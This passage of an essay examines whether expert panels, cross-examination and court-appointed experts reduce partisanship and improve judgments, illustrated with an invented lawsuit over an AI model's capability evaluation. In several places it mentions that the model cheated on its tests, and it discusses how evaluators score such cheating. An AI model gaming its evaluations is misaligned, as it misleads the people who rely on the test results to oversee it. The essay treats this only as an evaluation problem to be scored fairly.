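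An opponent makes misreporting riskier only if they can detect it. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (2022) argues that when prosecutors in criminal trials rely on the output of statistical programs, defence lawyers need to obtain information about the software through discovery and subpoenas, the legal procedures for demanding evidence, before they can test it properly. An outside expert who disputes a developer's claim about an AI model is in much the same position. If only the developer has the logs, its expert can misreport at little risk, even with a rival expert at the hearing.

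### A judge who cannot rank the interpretations

Rival experts may see the same data and disagree about what it means, as they could over METR's test runs. *Adversarial decision-making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models this situation. Each party proposes an interpretation of the shared evidence, and the court picks the one that seems to fit better. If the court can rank interpretations perfectly, both parties propose the best possible one, because either could beat a stretched interpretation with a slightly less stretched one.

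A real court makes mistakes. If P and D measure how well the plaintiff's and the defendant's interpretations fit the evidence, then the plaintiff wins with probability P^λ / (P^λ + D^λ), where λ measures how well the court can tell which interpretation fits better. Suppose the plaintiff's interpretation fits four times as well. The plaintiff then wins 50% of the time if λ is 0, 80% if λ is 1, and 94% if λ is 2.

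Since a worse interpretation now has a chance of winning, both parties make theirs more extreme, accepting some loss of credibility for a bigger win. If one side loses less credibility than the other by doing this, the errors don't cancel. Froeb and colleagues find that the court's decisions then favour the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at comparing interpretations, or as the amount of evidence grows.

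METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol look lopsided in this way. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, so it extends much further above the estimate than below it. An expert arguing for a high figure could probably exaggerate more than one arguing for a low figure before the judge noticed a poor fit.

### How a search for experts misleads the judge

Rival experts can mislead a judge even if neither exaggerates. Suppose experts' honest estimates of some quantity are normally distributed around the truth. Each side consults several experts and hires the one whose estimate suits it best. The judge knows nothing about the search and takes the midpoint of the two estimates.

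The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the centre, and the lowest lies equally far below it. If each side consults ten experts and presents the most favourable one, the two biases cancel at the midpoint. If one side consults thirty and the other consults three, the biases are about 2.04 and 0.85, and the midpoint moves towards the side that consulted more experts by (2.04 − 0.85)/2, or about 0.6 standard deviations.

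The number of experts each side consults could decide the invented lawsuit over GPT-5.6 Sol, in which extra safeguards apply if the model's time horizon is above 24 hours. Suppose the true horizon is 26 hours and honest estimates have a standard deviation of 5 hours. If each side consults ten experts and calls the one whose estimate helps it most, Dr Dunn will on average testify to 18.3 hours for the developer and Dr Reed to 33.7 for the regulator, and the midpoint is correct. If the developer consults thirty and the regulator three, the averages become 15.8 and 30.2. The midpoint is then 23 hours, so the developer wins a case it should lose, even though both experts gave their sincere opinion.

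A judge who knew about the searches could correct for them. Adding 2.04 standard deviations (10.2 hours) to Dr Dunn's figure gives 26 hours, as does subtracting 0.85 standard deviations (4.2 hours) from Dr Reed's. The parties need only disclose how many experts they consulted and roughly how widely honest opinions vary.

Rival advocates can produce a more accurate estimate than a neutral expert, because an estimate that is the lowest of thirty carries some information about the other twenty-nine. With ten experts consulted on each side, the midpoint of the two sides' estimates has a typical error (the root mean square) of about 0.41 standard deviations. With thirty against three it is about 0.75, while a single neutral expert picked at random has a typical error of 1. Averaging three neutral experts reduces the error to 0.58, which is better than thirty against three but worse than ten against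 ten. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, reach a similar conclusion, that neither system is always better. In their related model, an adversarial court compares each side's most favourable evidence and an inquisitorial court averages a sample.

However, a neutral expert's mistakes favour each side about equally over many cases, whereas a lopsided search favours the richer side every time. The calculation also assumes that experts make independent errors, and neither procedure would correct a mistake shared by the whole field.

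One side may well be able to search for evidence more thoroughly than the other. In *Expert Asymmetry*, Granato, Callister and Pang (2026) report that defendants in securities litigation have an advantage in experts. They argue that a similar advantage is probably unavoidable in class actions over toxic substances or consumer protection, and is a reason to use more court-appointed experts. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) find that adversarial trials deliver any given standard of justice at a lower social cost than inquisitorial ones. But each party's wealth limits what it can spend on investigation, so the inquisitorial procedure may be better overall. A small research group that challenges a leading AI company would face the same problem.

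### Why cross-examination needs a reply

Cross-examination is supposed to catch an expert who leaves out inconvenient evidence. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) uses a model to test whether it does. In the model, a plaintiff presents one piece of favourable evidence and may be hiding a second, decisive piece that helps the defendant. The defendant's lawyer cannot prove that the plaintiff is hiding anything, but can ask questions that trip up a plaintiff who is hiding evidence more often than one who is not.

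The lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail cross-examination as often as possible, so he or she asks the harshest questions that will still influence the court. In equilibrium, the court is exactly undecided after a failure and rules for the defendant. In Fluet and Lanzi's numerical example, 85% of the plaintiffs who hid evidence fail, as do 44% of those who hid nothing. The second group is much larger, so these figures imply that about seven in ten of the plaintiffs who fail had hidden nothing. Half of those who fail should have won. So for any given body of evidence, cross-examination replaces mistakes in the plaintiff's favour with an equal number in the defendant's.

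Cross-examination also discourages both sides from investigating. In the example, the plaintiff's chance of finding the evidence falls from 86% to 79%, because evidence is less likely to win the case. The defendant's chance of finding counter-evidence falls from 50% to 31%, because the defendant can ask hostile questions instead. Overall, the court makes more mistakes with cross-examination than without it.

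Fluet and Lanzi find that redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer lets the witness explain an answer that looked bad, corrects much of this. Cross-examination followed by redirect reduces errors to the minimum possible for the evidence the plaintiff has gathered, though the plaintiff still has less reason to gather it. They treat questioning by the court as a possible substitute for redirect. This is an argument for judge-led questioning, because a judge can ask the question that would let a witness explain, which a skilled cross-examiner avoids.

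The argument is limited because questioning in this model is a way to detect hidden evidence, whereas a dispute about AI may arise from faulty reasoning about evidence that everyone has seen. The court in the model also knows exactly how much a bad answer should count against a witness, but a judge who is new to AI evaluations might give too much weight to a nervous answer or overlook a seriously bad one.

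### What a panel would change

Hearing the experts together should help most when a judge struggles to compare their interpretations. The judge can ask both the same question and hear each respond to the other, which amounts to raising λ in Froeb and colleagues' model. Parties that expect a more discerning judge would gain less from an extreme position and might choose more moderate experts.

Experts may also have more to lose by misreporting when a knowledgeable opponent is at the same hearing. In Vaccari's model, that should narrow the range of cases in which experts misreport. But this applies only to claims the opponent can check.

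The expert conference and joint statement make each expert's assumptions visible before the hearing, which helps the judge in the same way. But they may weaken the search for evidence if the experts become too co-operative. The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model search hard because each wants to win, and a party that expects its expert to compromise in private may spend less on searching. The effect may be small, because most of the search is probably over by the time the experts meet.

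Judge-led questioning gives experts a chance to reply to hostile questions, and gives the judge control over what the parties present. That control may matter more than it seems, because Emons and Fluet find that parties who have to pay to present evidence rarely reveal everything. A judge who takes an active role may get a better outcome, in some cases by barring one party from reporting at all. Similarly, a bigger panel is not always better. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, a decision-maker can be worse off with a larger number of informed parties, because each reveals less when it expects the others to reveal more.

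Limiting cross-examination should protect some honest experts from looking evasive, but it should also let some who hid evidence escape.

None of these features changes who selects the experts, how many candidates each side rejected, how much money each side had or who can inspect the AI model. The judge could ask Dr Dunn how many other experts the developer consulted, but Dr Dunn may not know. In the selection example, both experts are sincere, so joint questioning would not expose any dishonesty. A judge who still took the midpoint would be wrong by 0.6 standard deviations. The panel would help only if the discussion showed why one estimate was unusual and so led the judge to give it less weight.

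### Predictions that experiments can test

If panels help judges compare interpretations, people who watch a panel should side with the better-supported expert more often than people who hear the same two experts separately. Extreme opinions should also sway them less. An experimenter who knows the right answer can measure both effects. The gain should be largest when one interpretation fits the evidence moderately better than the other. It should be small when the difference is obvious, because people who hear the experts separately would usually pick the better interpretation too. There should be no gain when the two fit equally well.

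The selection calculation gives a more precise prediction. If one side chooses its expert from thirty candidates and the other from three, a panel alone should do little to reduce the error, while telling the decision-maker how many candidates each side considered should reduce it a lot. If a panel removed the error without that information, the result would be evidence against the calculation and would suggest that judges learn more from the experts' reasons than the midpoint rule allows.

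An expert may favour a side because that side chose them for their opinion, or because working for a side puts pressure on them. Experiments on partisanship need to separate these two causes. If the experimenter assigns experts to sides at random, any bias must come from the pressure. Such an experiment can show whether the panel format restrains that pressure, but not whether a panel would correct for a party's search for a favourable expert.

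Fluet and Lanzi's model predicts that hostile questions alone will lead decision-makers to reject honest experts more often, and that follow-up questions from a judge will prevent some of those rejections. The follow-up questions will also sometimes lead decision-makers to accept an expert who did hide something, so an experimenter has to count both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances.

A panel's advantage should shrink when one expert relies on evidence that the other cannot inspect. An experimenter could test this by staging the same dispute twice, first with logs that both experts have read and then with logs that only one has read. If accuracy dropped sharply the second time, regulators of frontier AI should secure access to the logs before they work on the format of the hearing.

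## Experiments on experts: does the panel format reduce partisanship?

Judges and lawyers have long complained that hired experts turn into advocates. *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* cites a survey in which American federal judges and attorneys named this as the most frequent problem with expert testimony. A panel hearing might reduce this partisanship if facing an opponent leads experts to moderate their opinions. Only one experiment appears to have tested this directly. Experts on its panels were as partisan as those who weren't, but the experiment was too small to rule out a worthwhile improvement.

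### Measuring adversarial allegiance

Court records can't easily show whether being hired changes an expert's opinion, because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, used deception to get around this problem. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review what looked like a real case, and led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. All of them read the same files on four repeat sex offenders, according to PBS's *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?*. They scored each offender on two standard tools. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits and relies heavily on the clinician's judgement, while the Static-99R is a more standardised estimate of the risk of reoffending.

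Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave the offenders higher risk scores. The gap reached d = 0.85, where d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. At that size, the average prosecution expert scores an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts do. The researchers later sent the participants their scores to compare with everyone else's. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still did not recognise their own bias.

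Later studies have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) review several in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. Two studies of Canadian experts found similar gaps in PCL-R scores. Sauerland and colleagues produced allegiance in mock experts by giving them a letter that argued the hiring side's position, but Arbiyah and colleagues could not produce it with the same materials.

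Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment also had a mixed result. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse, and told each participant that either the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court wanted their opinion. The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly (p = 0.06). But when participants listed the evidence that had most influenced them, those working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer. The difference was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, and was barely significant.

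The effect may have been weaker partly because German experts learn to rule out every other explanation before calling a statement credible, which kept ratings low in all three groups. The participants also knew they were in a study and earned a voucher worth €5 or €7. Murrie's experts thought they were doing paid work on a real case, so his result is probably a better guide to what happens in litigation.

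### The experiment on panels

Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, recruited clinicians and advanced doctoral students in clinical psychology. They classified each participant as favouring the prosecution or the defence, based on existing attitudes, then randomly assigned participants to work as adversarial, panel or court-appointed experts. All participants assessed whether a mock defendant was criminally responsible for his part in a bank robbery.

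Participants reviewed the evidence, wrote a report and testified in a mock courtroom. The panel experts also wrote a joint report with an opponent. After each stage, participants judged whether the defendant was responsible and rated how strongly they held him responsible.

In a preprint of the paper, Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2020) said they had expected opposing panel experts to converge in their opinions and to give more balanced reports and testimony. Instead, prosecution experts rated the defendant as far more responsible than defence experts did, whatever the format (d = 1.87, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.67). A gap that large means that the average prosecution expert holds the defendant more responsible than about 97% of defence experts do. The gap did not shrink as the case went on. Reports were similar in the two formats, and testimony differed only minimally.

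The average ratings of panel experts and adversarial experts differed by only d = 0.04. The published abstract gives the confidence interval as 0.64 to 0.71, which must be an error because 0.04 lies outside it. The lower limit is almost certainly missing a minus sign, since the midpoint between −0.64 and 0.71 is 0.035, which rounds to 0.04. The corrected interval is also about as wide as expected for a comparison of 34 people, as is the interval around 1.87.

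The d of 0.04 compares the average rating under each format, with both sides combined, so it does not measure how much panels reduce bias. If panels made prosecution experts one point less severe and defence experts one point more severe, the gap between the sides would shrink by two points, but the average would stay the same and d would still be close to zero. The evidence against panels is that the gap between the sides persisted.

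The experiment could easily have missed a partial improvement. If the 34 partisan experts were divided evenly, each combination of side and format had eight or nine people. I roughly estimate that an experiment of that size would have about a one in four chance of detecting an effect if panels halved the gap, and about a three in four chance if they removed it entirely. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that panels do not eliminate allegiance, but it provides little evidence about whether they reduce it.

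Many participants also dropped out. Of the 93 who rated the defendant after reviewing the evidence, 52 finished their reports and 48 testified. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if different kinds of people leave each one. If stubborn experts found the joint report frustrating and quit, for example, the remaining panel experts would seem more moderate than those on a real panel. Losing the people most willing to compromise would instead make panels look less effective than they are. The ratings from all 93 participants can't rule out either bias, because they were collected before anyone had worked with an opponent.

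The researchers assigned the format at random, but not the side, so the gap of 1.87 combines the views people already had with the effect of working for a side. This is realistic, since lawyers also prefer experts who lean their way. But the gap can't be compared directly with Murrie's 0.85, which measures the effect of the hiring side alone, on a different task.

### Why the joint report changed so little

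Two experts can properly complete a joint report by recording that they disagree. In this experiment, the sides already disagreed strongly after reading the evidence, and few facts could prove either of them wrong about criminal responsibility. For example, two clinicians may agree about a man's symptoms but disagree about whether he understood that robbing a bank was wrong.

Experts may also discount what an opponent tells them. According to *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, forensic evaluators acknowledge bias in their peers' judgements more than in their own. An expert who thinks this way might attribute an opponent's disagreement to bias. Perillo and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

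Experts can converge quickly when a question has a provable answer and nobody has a side. In *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015) asked 12 researchers with doctorates how likely it was that a defendant had used a stairwell, given that facial recognition software had identified the defendant as having done so. The software correctly identifies 99% of people who used the stairwell but wrongly identifies 11% of those who didn't, and only 10% of the people in the building used it. Out of 1,000 people, the software would pick out 99 of the 100 who used the stairwell and 99 of the 900 who didn't, so the probability is 50%. Ten of the researchers got this right at first, and all 12 did after exchanging their reasoning anonymously.

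Wong and colleagues then gave the problem to 580 people recruited through scientific societies. They told some that the prosecution had hired them, told others that the defence had, and did not tell the rest who had hired them. Of those who answered without help, 88% were wrong. These people then learned that the 12 researchers had unanimously answered 50%, and could revise their answers. Their average error fell only from 33.7 to 27.7 percentage points, so many evidently kept a wrong answer. Another group saw the researchers' answer before responding and did 3.5 points better than those who had not seen it. But this advantage disappeared when Wong and colleagues excluded 98 people who might have misunderstood the question.

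The experiment found only weak signs of allegiance. Prosecution experts' errors were about 3.7 points larger than those of defence experts, but the measure did not distinguish errors that helped the prosecution from errors that hurt it. Experts who did not know which side they were on were not clearly more accurate than those who did.

### Court-appointed experts

Perillo and colleagues' court-appointed experts had the same mix of prior attitudes as the partisan ones, but worked for neither side. Margaret Bull Kovera, a co-author who led the research programme, told the US National Science Foundation in a report reproduced by the grants database Grantome that prior attitudes did not influence these experts' ratings. Attitudes seem to have mattered much more when people also worked for the side they favoured. Kovera concludes that court-appointed experts may be one way to make American courts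 fairer.

This group was small too, with only about 14 people working for the court if 34 of the 48 who testified were partisan experts. Comparing seven people with seven others would probably have revealed a gap as large as 1.87, but more often than not it would have missed a gap of one standard deviation. Court appointment probably reduces bias, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

Experts may disagree even when neither side has hired them. Hawaii's courts appoint three evaluators in each case, and The Jury Expert's *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2013) uses their opinions to study disagreement that loyalty to one side is unlikely to explain. Comparing their disagreements with those of hired experts on similar questions would help show how much of the disagreement between experts in an ordinary court case comes from partisanship.

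*A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* argues that neutral experts must be paid by a source with no stake in the outcome, and that American courts can't currently afford them. A cheaper option is for the two sides to share an expert. *Innovative Referral Strategies*, from ILPPP, a forensic institute at the University of Virginia, encourages prosecution and defence lawyers to request one evaluation together, with both able to ask questions and supply information. The institute says this makes the evaluator's opinion less likely to drift towards one side.

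### Which experts lawyers want

A panel could reduce partisanship by leading lawyers to hire more moderate experts, even if it never changed an expert's mind. Kovera's programme included a study of mock jurors and an experiment on this question.

The researchers randomly assigned lawyers to prepare for either adversarial testimony or a panel. The lawyers read about the defendant's mental state, then evaluated the résumés of six experts, who had high or low expertise and high, low or ambiguous bias. Both groups rated the highly biased experts as the most desirable and differed only in how they rated the others. Lawyers preparing for adversarial testimony preferred low-bias experts to ambiguous ones, while those preparing for a panel rated the two about equally.

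When the lawyers had to choose one expert to hire, however, 56% picked the highly credible expert with low bias, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Neither the format nor the side they represented affected their choice.

Lawyers may have rated biased experts as desirable because a favourable opinion is useful, then hesitated to hire an expert the other side could easily discredit. If so, ordinary cross-examination already discourages lawyers from hiring the most obviously biased experts, which leaves less for a panel to improve. But choosing among six résumés is much easier than hiring an expert in practice, when lawyers can ask many experts for their opinions before choosing one. The experiment could not show whether a panel would shorten that search.

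This evidence is also less reliable than the published experiment on experts. Kovera's report omits the number of lawyers who took part, and her CV lists the study as conference papers from 2015 and 2023, with no journal article (Kovera, 2025).

### Employment, funding and long-held views in AI disputes

Nobody appears to have run an experiment of this kind on AI experts, whose commitments may be stronger than those of the experts in these studies. A developer's witness might be an employee who owns shares in the company. A critic might depend on a funder who is worried about AI risk, or have defended the same position in public for ten years. Murrie's experts had no such ties to either side, yet their scores shifted when they believed that one side had hired them for a single job. A salary or a public reputation would probably have at least as much influence, although a judge can see these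 ties and allow for them.

Perillo and colleagues' experiment is the closer comparison, because its partisan experts worked for a side they already favoured. AI experts often do the same, since someone who thinks a company is reckless is unlikely to take a job there. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists and found similar self-selection. In death penalty cases, 68% said they would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would refuse all three. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those willing to work for any of the three. No one would work for the prosecution but not the defence. Neal expects similar patterns in other fields, though the survey measured what people said they would do, not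 which cases they took.

A court that appoints its own experts can avoid people with a financial interest in the developer and can pay the experts itself, but it can't remove an opinion that an expert has held for years. In Perillo and colleagues' study, the attitudes of court-appointed experts did not affect their ratings, but those attitudes were general leanings towards the prosecution or the defence. An AI researcher may already have published an answer to the exact question before the court, and would have to retract it publicly to take a different view.

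Giving experts less room to interpret the evidence may work better. In Murrie's experiment, the hiring side influenced scores on the PCL-R more than scores on the more standardised Static-99R. The experts in the invented lawsuit over GPT-5.6 Sol have that room because each can choose how to score the model's cheating. If both sides had to agree on a scoring rule before the tests began, neither could choose the rule that gave it the better result.

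Making experts organise their reasoning may not be enough to reduce partisanship. Half of Otzipka and Volbert's participants compared each piece of evidence with three rival explanations. This structured method did not significantly change their ratings or the evidence they relied on. These participants still decided for themselves which evidence mattered most. A scoring rule for AI tests would have to fix how each result counts towards the final figure.

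People who don't know which side they are helping could also do some of the work. Researchers who classify a model's test runs as honest or cheating don't need to know which company made the model or who is paying them. Hiding this from an expert who has to testify about a well-known incident would be much harder.

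## Experiments on decision-makers: which format leads to better judgments?

A panel hearing could help a judge choose between two experts even if both remain as partisan as Perillo and colleagues found them. Only two experiments appear to have tested this, both with mock jurors in an insanity case. In one, the panel format stopped jurors from favouring the expert with better credentials. In the other, it changed neither what jurors understood nor their verdicts. Neither case had a known correct verdict, so the experiments could not show whether panels make findings more accurate. Other experiments have correct answers, but they compare different things, such as who questions the witnesses or whether listeners notice a flawed study.

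### Mock jurors who watched a panel

In the first experiment, the mock-juror study in Kovera's research programme, people eligible for jury service watched a one-hour re-enactment of a robbery trial in which the defendant claimed to have been insane. According to the project report on Grantome, the researchers varied whether the experts testified as a panel or separately, whether they spoke plainly or in jargon, which side's expert had the better credentials, and how strongly the evidence supported insanity.

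Stronger evidence influenced the jurors' verdicts. When the experts testified separately, jurors also tended to side with the one who had better credentials, however strong the evidence was, but credentials made no difference when the experts testified as a panel. Psychologists call a credential a heuristic cue, a shortcut that a listener can use instead of working through the argument.

Credentials were unrelated to the quality of the evidence in this trial, so jurors who followed them were relying on an irrelevant cue. In real disputes, credentials are usually somewhat informative. For example, a judge hearing evidence on an AI model should care whether an expert has ever run a capability evaluation. The panel's effect would be most useful where both experts are competent but one is more famous.

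The report gives neither the number of jurors nor the size of the effects. The four variations produce 16 versions of the trial, so each version may have had few viewers. An effect can also show up in one format but not the other by chance. The researchers would have to compare the influence of credentials directly across the two formats to show that the panel weakened it, and the report doesn't say whether they did. It also doesn't say that jurors who watched a panel responded more to the strength of the evidence, which would have been the best sign of better judgment.

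Krauss, Gongola and colleagues (2018), in *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub*, tested 150 people from a jury pool. They compared a panel with traditional testimony, and experts hired by the parties with experts appointed by the court. The panel did not improve jurors' understanding, and neither the format nor the source of the experts changed verdicts. Jurors' existing attitudes towards the insanity defence did affect how well they understood the testimony, what they thought of each expert and which verdict they gave.

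The panel did make experts who favoured the defence seem more credible than in traditional testimony. Perhaps an unpopular position seems more credible when an opponent discusses it seriously. That might correct a prejudice against the insanity defence, or it might make a weak opinion seem stronger than it is. We can't tell which from the experiment, because there was no correct verdict to compare against. An expert with an unusual view of AI risk could benefit in the same way, whether or not the view is right.

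A study of this size could easily have missed a moderate effect on verdicts. If half the jurors saw each format and verdicts split about evenly, it had roughly a four in five chance of detecting a 23-percentage-point shift, but only about a one in four chance of detecting a 10-point shift.

### Why the two results are compatible

Kovera's team looked at how much credentials mattered within each format, while Krauss and colleagues compared the formats overall. A panel can change the effect of credentials without changing the overall result. Suppose that after separate testimony, 60% of jurors find the defendant insane when the defence expert has better credentials, and 40% do when the prosecution expert has them. After a panel, 50% do in both cases. The panel has removed a 20-point effect of credentials, but the average is 50% in both formats, so a study that compares only the averages will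 find no difference between them.

Attitudes are another reason. Hearing two psychologists together may help a juror compare them, but it gives the juror little reason to reconsider whether insanity should excuse a crime. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reviews research in which prior views shape how people read evidence. In one early experiment, people read about one study that found that the death penalty deters crime and another that did not. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study on their own side more convincing, and the mixed evidence moved them further apart. Law students and state judges showed a similar preference when rating death penalty research, so legal training does not seem to prevent it. Scientific training may not either, since in a study of climate change that Hans cites, the more scientifically literate participants were more biased.

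A legislator who has spent years warning about AI or opposing its regulation would probably resemble the jurors with strong views on insanity. A regulator with no settled view on how to score a software test might be easier to help.

Both experiments also left out questions from the decision-maker, a central feature of a real panel, because the mock jurors could only watch. Butt's *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the United States* explains that the judge who moderates a panel usually also decides the facts, and can ask whatever he or she needs to know. The Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016) states that Australia, where panels are common, does not use them in jury trials. If the main benefit of a panel comes from the decision-maker's own questions, these experiments would underestimate that benefit.

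But judges may share the jurors' other weaknesses. Hans reports that judges rely on many of the same mental shortcuts as other people, and cites a study in which only 7.35% of American federal judges had majored in science or technology.

### Adversarial and judge-led procedure in the laboratory

Since the 1970s, researchers have also compared adversarial and judge-led procedures. In most of these experiments, students played the roles, and the evidence consisted of facts about an ordinary dispute rather than expert opinion.

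*Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (Thibaut, Walker and Lind, 1972) reported one of the first comparisons. The researchers gave some participants an expectation about an assault case by first showing them similar cases that all pointed the same way. Participants then heard the facts, either from one presenter who covered both sides or from two presenters who each took one side. The expectation influenced final judgments less when there were two presenters. A neutral summary seems easier to fit to an existing belief than a case made by someone trying to overturn that belief. Panels keep this advantage as long as the experts really disagree in front of the judge.

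*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), by the same researchers, examined the search for evidence. Law students played lawyers who could buy facts about a case, and the researchers controlled how many of the available facts favoured each side. Lawyers whose client had the weaker case searched harder than neutral investigators did. Lawyers with the stronger case did not search as hard, so the decision-maker received a more evenly balanced set of facts than the full record.

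To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 75% of the facts favour the claimant. A neutral investigator who buys 20 facts will report about 15 for the claimant and 5 for the defendant, which is the true proportion. Now suppose the claimant's lawyer buys 8 facts, the defendant's lawyer buys 16, and each presents only the facts that help their client. The judge hears about 6 facts for the claimant and 4 for the defendant, a ratio of three to two instead of three to one.

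This result supports both sides of the debate about adversarial procedure. The harder search might turn up the one fact that reverses a wrong decision, which a neutral investigator might have stopped too soon to find. But a decision-maker who treats the facts presented as a fair sample will think the dispute is closer than it is. A panel would correct that impression only if somebody asked how much evidence each side had found and left out. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a judge would want to know how many test runs each expert had examined, as well as the contents of the few each chose to discuss.

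*Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, a 1980 study by Blair Sheppard and Neil Vidmar, examined how lawyers affect testimony before a hearing. Participants playing lawyers interviewed others who had watched a simulated fight. Some lawyers represented one of the people in the fight, while others were neutral. The witnesses then testified to a judge who had not seen the fight. Those whom a partisan lawyer had interviewed tended to give accounts that favoured the lawyer's client. In 1983 Vidmar and Nancy Laird found a similar shift among witnesses who merely knew which party had called them to testify.

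The witnesses in these studies were reporting what they had seen, so honest differences of interpretation don't explain the distortion. Because it happened before the hearing, a judge's questions would come too late to prevent it. The rule that keeps lawyers out of an expert conference offers some protection, but by then the experts have usually worked with those lawyers for months.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues tested whether questioning by the parties or by the judge is better at uncovering a hidden fact. Participants played the parties and the judge in a simulated dispute in which one party knew something damaging to its own case. Questioning by the judge revealed the fact more often when only that party knew about it, but questioning by the parties worked better when the opponent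 also had some information about it.

That finding suits a procedure in which both an opposing expert and a judge ask questions. The expert can question a developer about what looks wrong in its test records if the expert has seen part of them, but a persistent judge may do better if only the developer has seen them. Neither version of the experiment resembled a full panel, though, and the hidden facts were simple enough for any participant to understand once revealed, whereas a judge could obtain a damaging log from an AI developer and not see why it mattered.

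In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), Thibaut and Walker argued that disputes about facts, including scientific ones, should go to a disinterested third party who controls both the evidence and the decision. They preferred adversarial procedure for disputes over who should get what, because people consider an outcome fairer when they have controlled how their own case was presented. On that view, the question of whether GPT-5.6 Sol can do a task calls for a different procedure from the question of how strictly to regulate its developer.

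### Whether cross-examination exposes weak science

American law relies heavily on cross-examination to protect juries from bad science. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check whether scientific evidence is reliable before admitting it. The court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to limit the influence of any weak science they admitted. Psychologists have tested that expectation by giving mock jurors the same testimony with or without a deliberate flaw. The flaw provides a partial ground truth, because jurors who understand the evidence should trust the flawed version less.

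In *Reasoning about scientific evidence*, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) used a hostile workplace case. They varied whether the expert's research measured what it claimed to measure (its construct validity), whether other scientists accepted it, and whether it resembled real life. Acceptance by other scientists and resemblance to real life affected how valid jurors thought the research was, but construct validity did not. Cross-examination did not make jurors more sensitive to construct validity.

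Later experiments show that people detect some flaws in studies more readily than others. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, compared a sound study with three flawed ones. Participants rated the study as worse when it lacked a control group, but not when it had a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced it. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reports that well-informed cross-examination helped jurors recognise a missing control group, but not poor construct validity or an unreliable psychological test.

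In a 2019 experiment by Chorn and Kovera, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?*, a psychologist testified about an intelligence test she had given. In one version, the test was highly reliable and she had no expectation about the score. In another she did have an expectation, and in a third the test was less reliable. Some of the 192 mock jurors heard a cross-examination in which she openly discussed these points and even admitted that the result could be invalid because she had tested only children whom the school already thought needed remedial classes. The cross-examination did not help jurors tell the better evidence from the worse. Chorn and Kovera accept that a different cross-examination might have worked, but find it hard to say what else the questions could have included.

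*Evaluating the influence of Daubert's cross-examination safeguard on attorneys' and jurors' judgments* (Austin, 2013) appears to be an earlier account of the same experiment. It is more relevant to panels because sometimes a lawyer asked the informed questions and sometimes a judge did. The researchers had wondered whether jurors would pay more attention to a judge, but the questions did not help in either case. This is a reason to doubt that judge-led questioning will educate an audience, though it does not show whether the questions would have helped the judge who asked them.

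The professionals did little better than the jurors. Among 111 judges, the quality of the intelligence test affected neither the decision to admit the evidence nor the ratings of its scientific quality, and only a small percentage wrote questions that would have exposed its weaknesses. The 95 lawyers rated the less reliable test lower, but they didn't write questions that would expose the problem. A judge who leads a panel therefore may not know what to ask. The opposing expert could point out the weaknesses instead, but only if the judge lets the experts raise points not on the agenda.

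Adding an opposing expert has not reliably taught jurors to spot flaws either. Levett and Kovera, in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors about unreliable expert evidence*, gave participants a written trial transcript and varied the quality of the defence expert's research. The transcript included either no opposing expert, a standard one, or one who criticised the research methods. The opposing expert made participants more sceptical of all the expert testimony, regardless of its quality. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, attributes this partly to beliefs that experts are "hired guns" and that a disagreement means the field has no consensus.

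Such general scepticism would be a serious problem in AI disputes, because a party with a weak case could benefit just by producing an expert who disagrees. A joint statement might reduce it by showing jurors or officials how much the experts agree on, but neither mock-jury experiment on panels tested that. Clearer presentation seems to help. Kovera describes a 2015 experiment by Jones and Kovera in which jurors became more sensitive to the quality of the evidence when an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to explain a study's flaws and why they undermined its conclusions. Dr Reed could use a similar demonstration to show a judge one of the model's cheating attempts, step by step.

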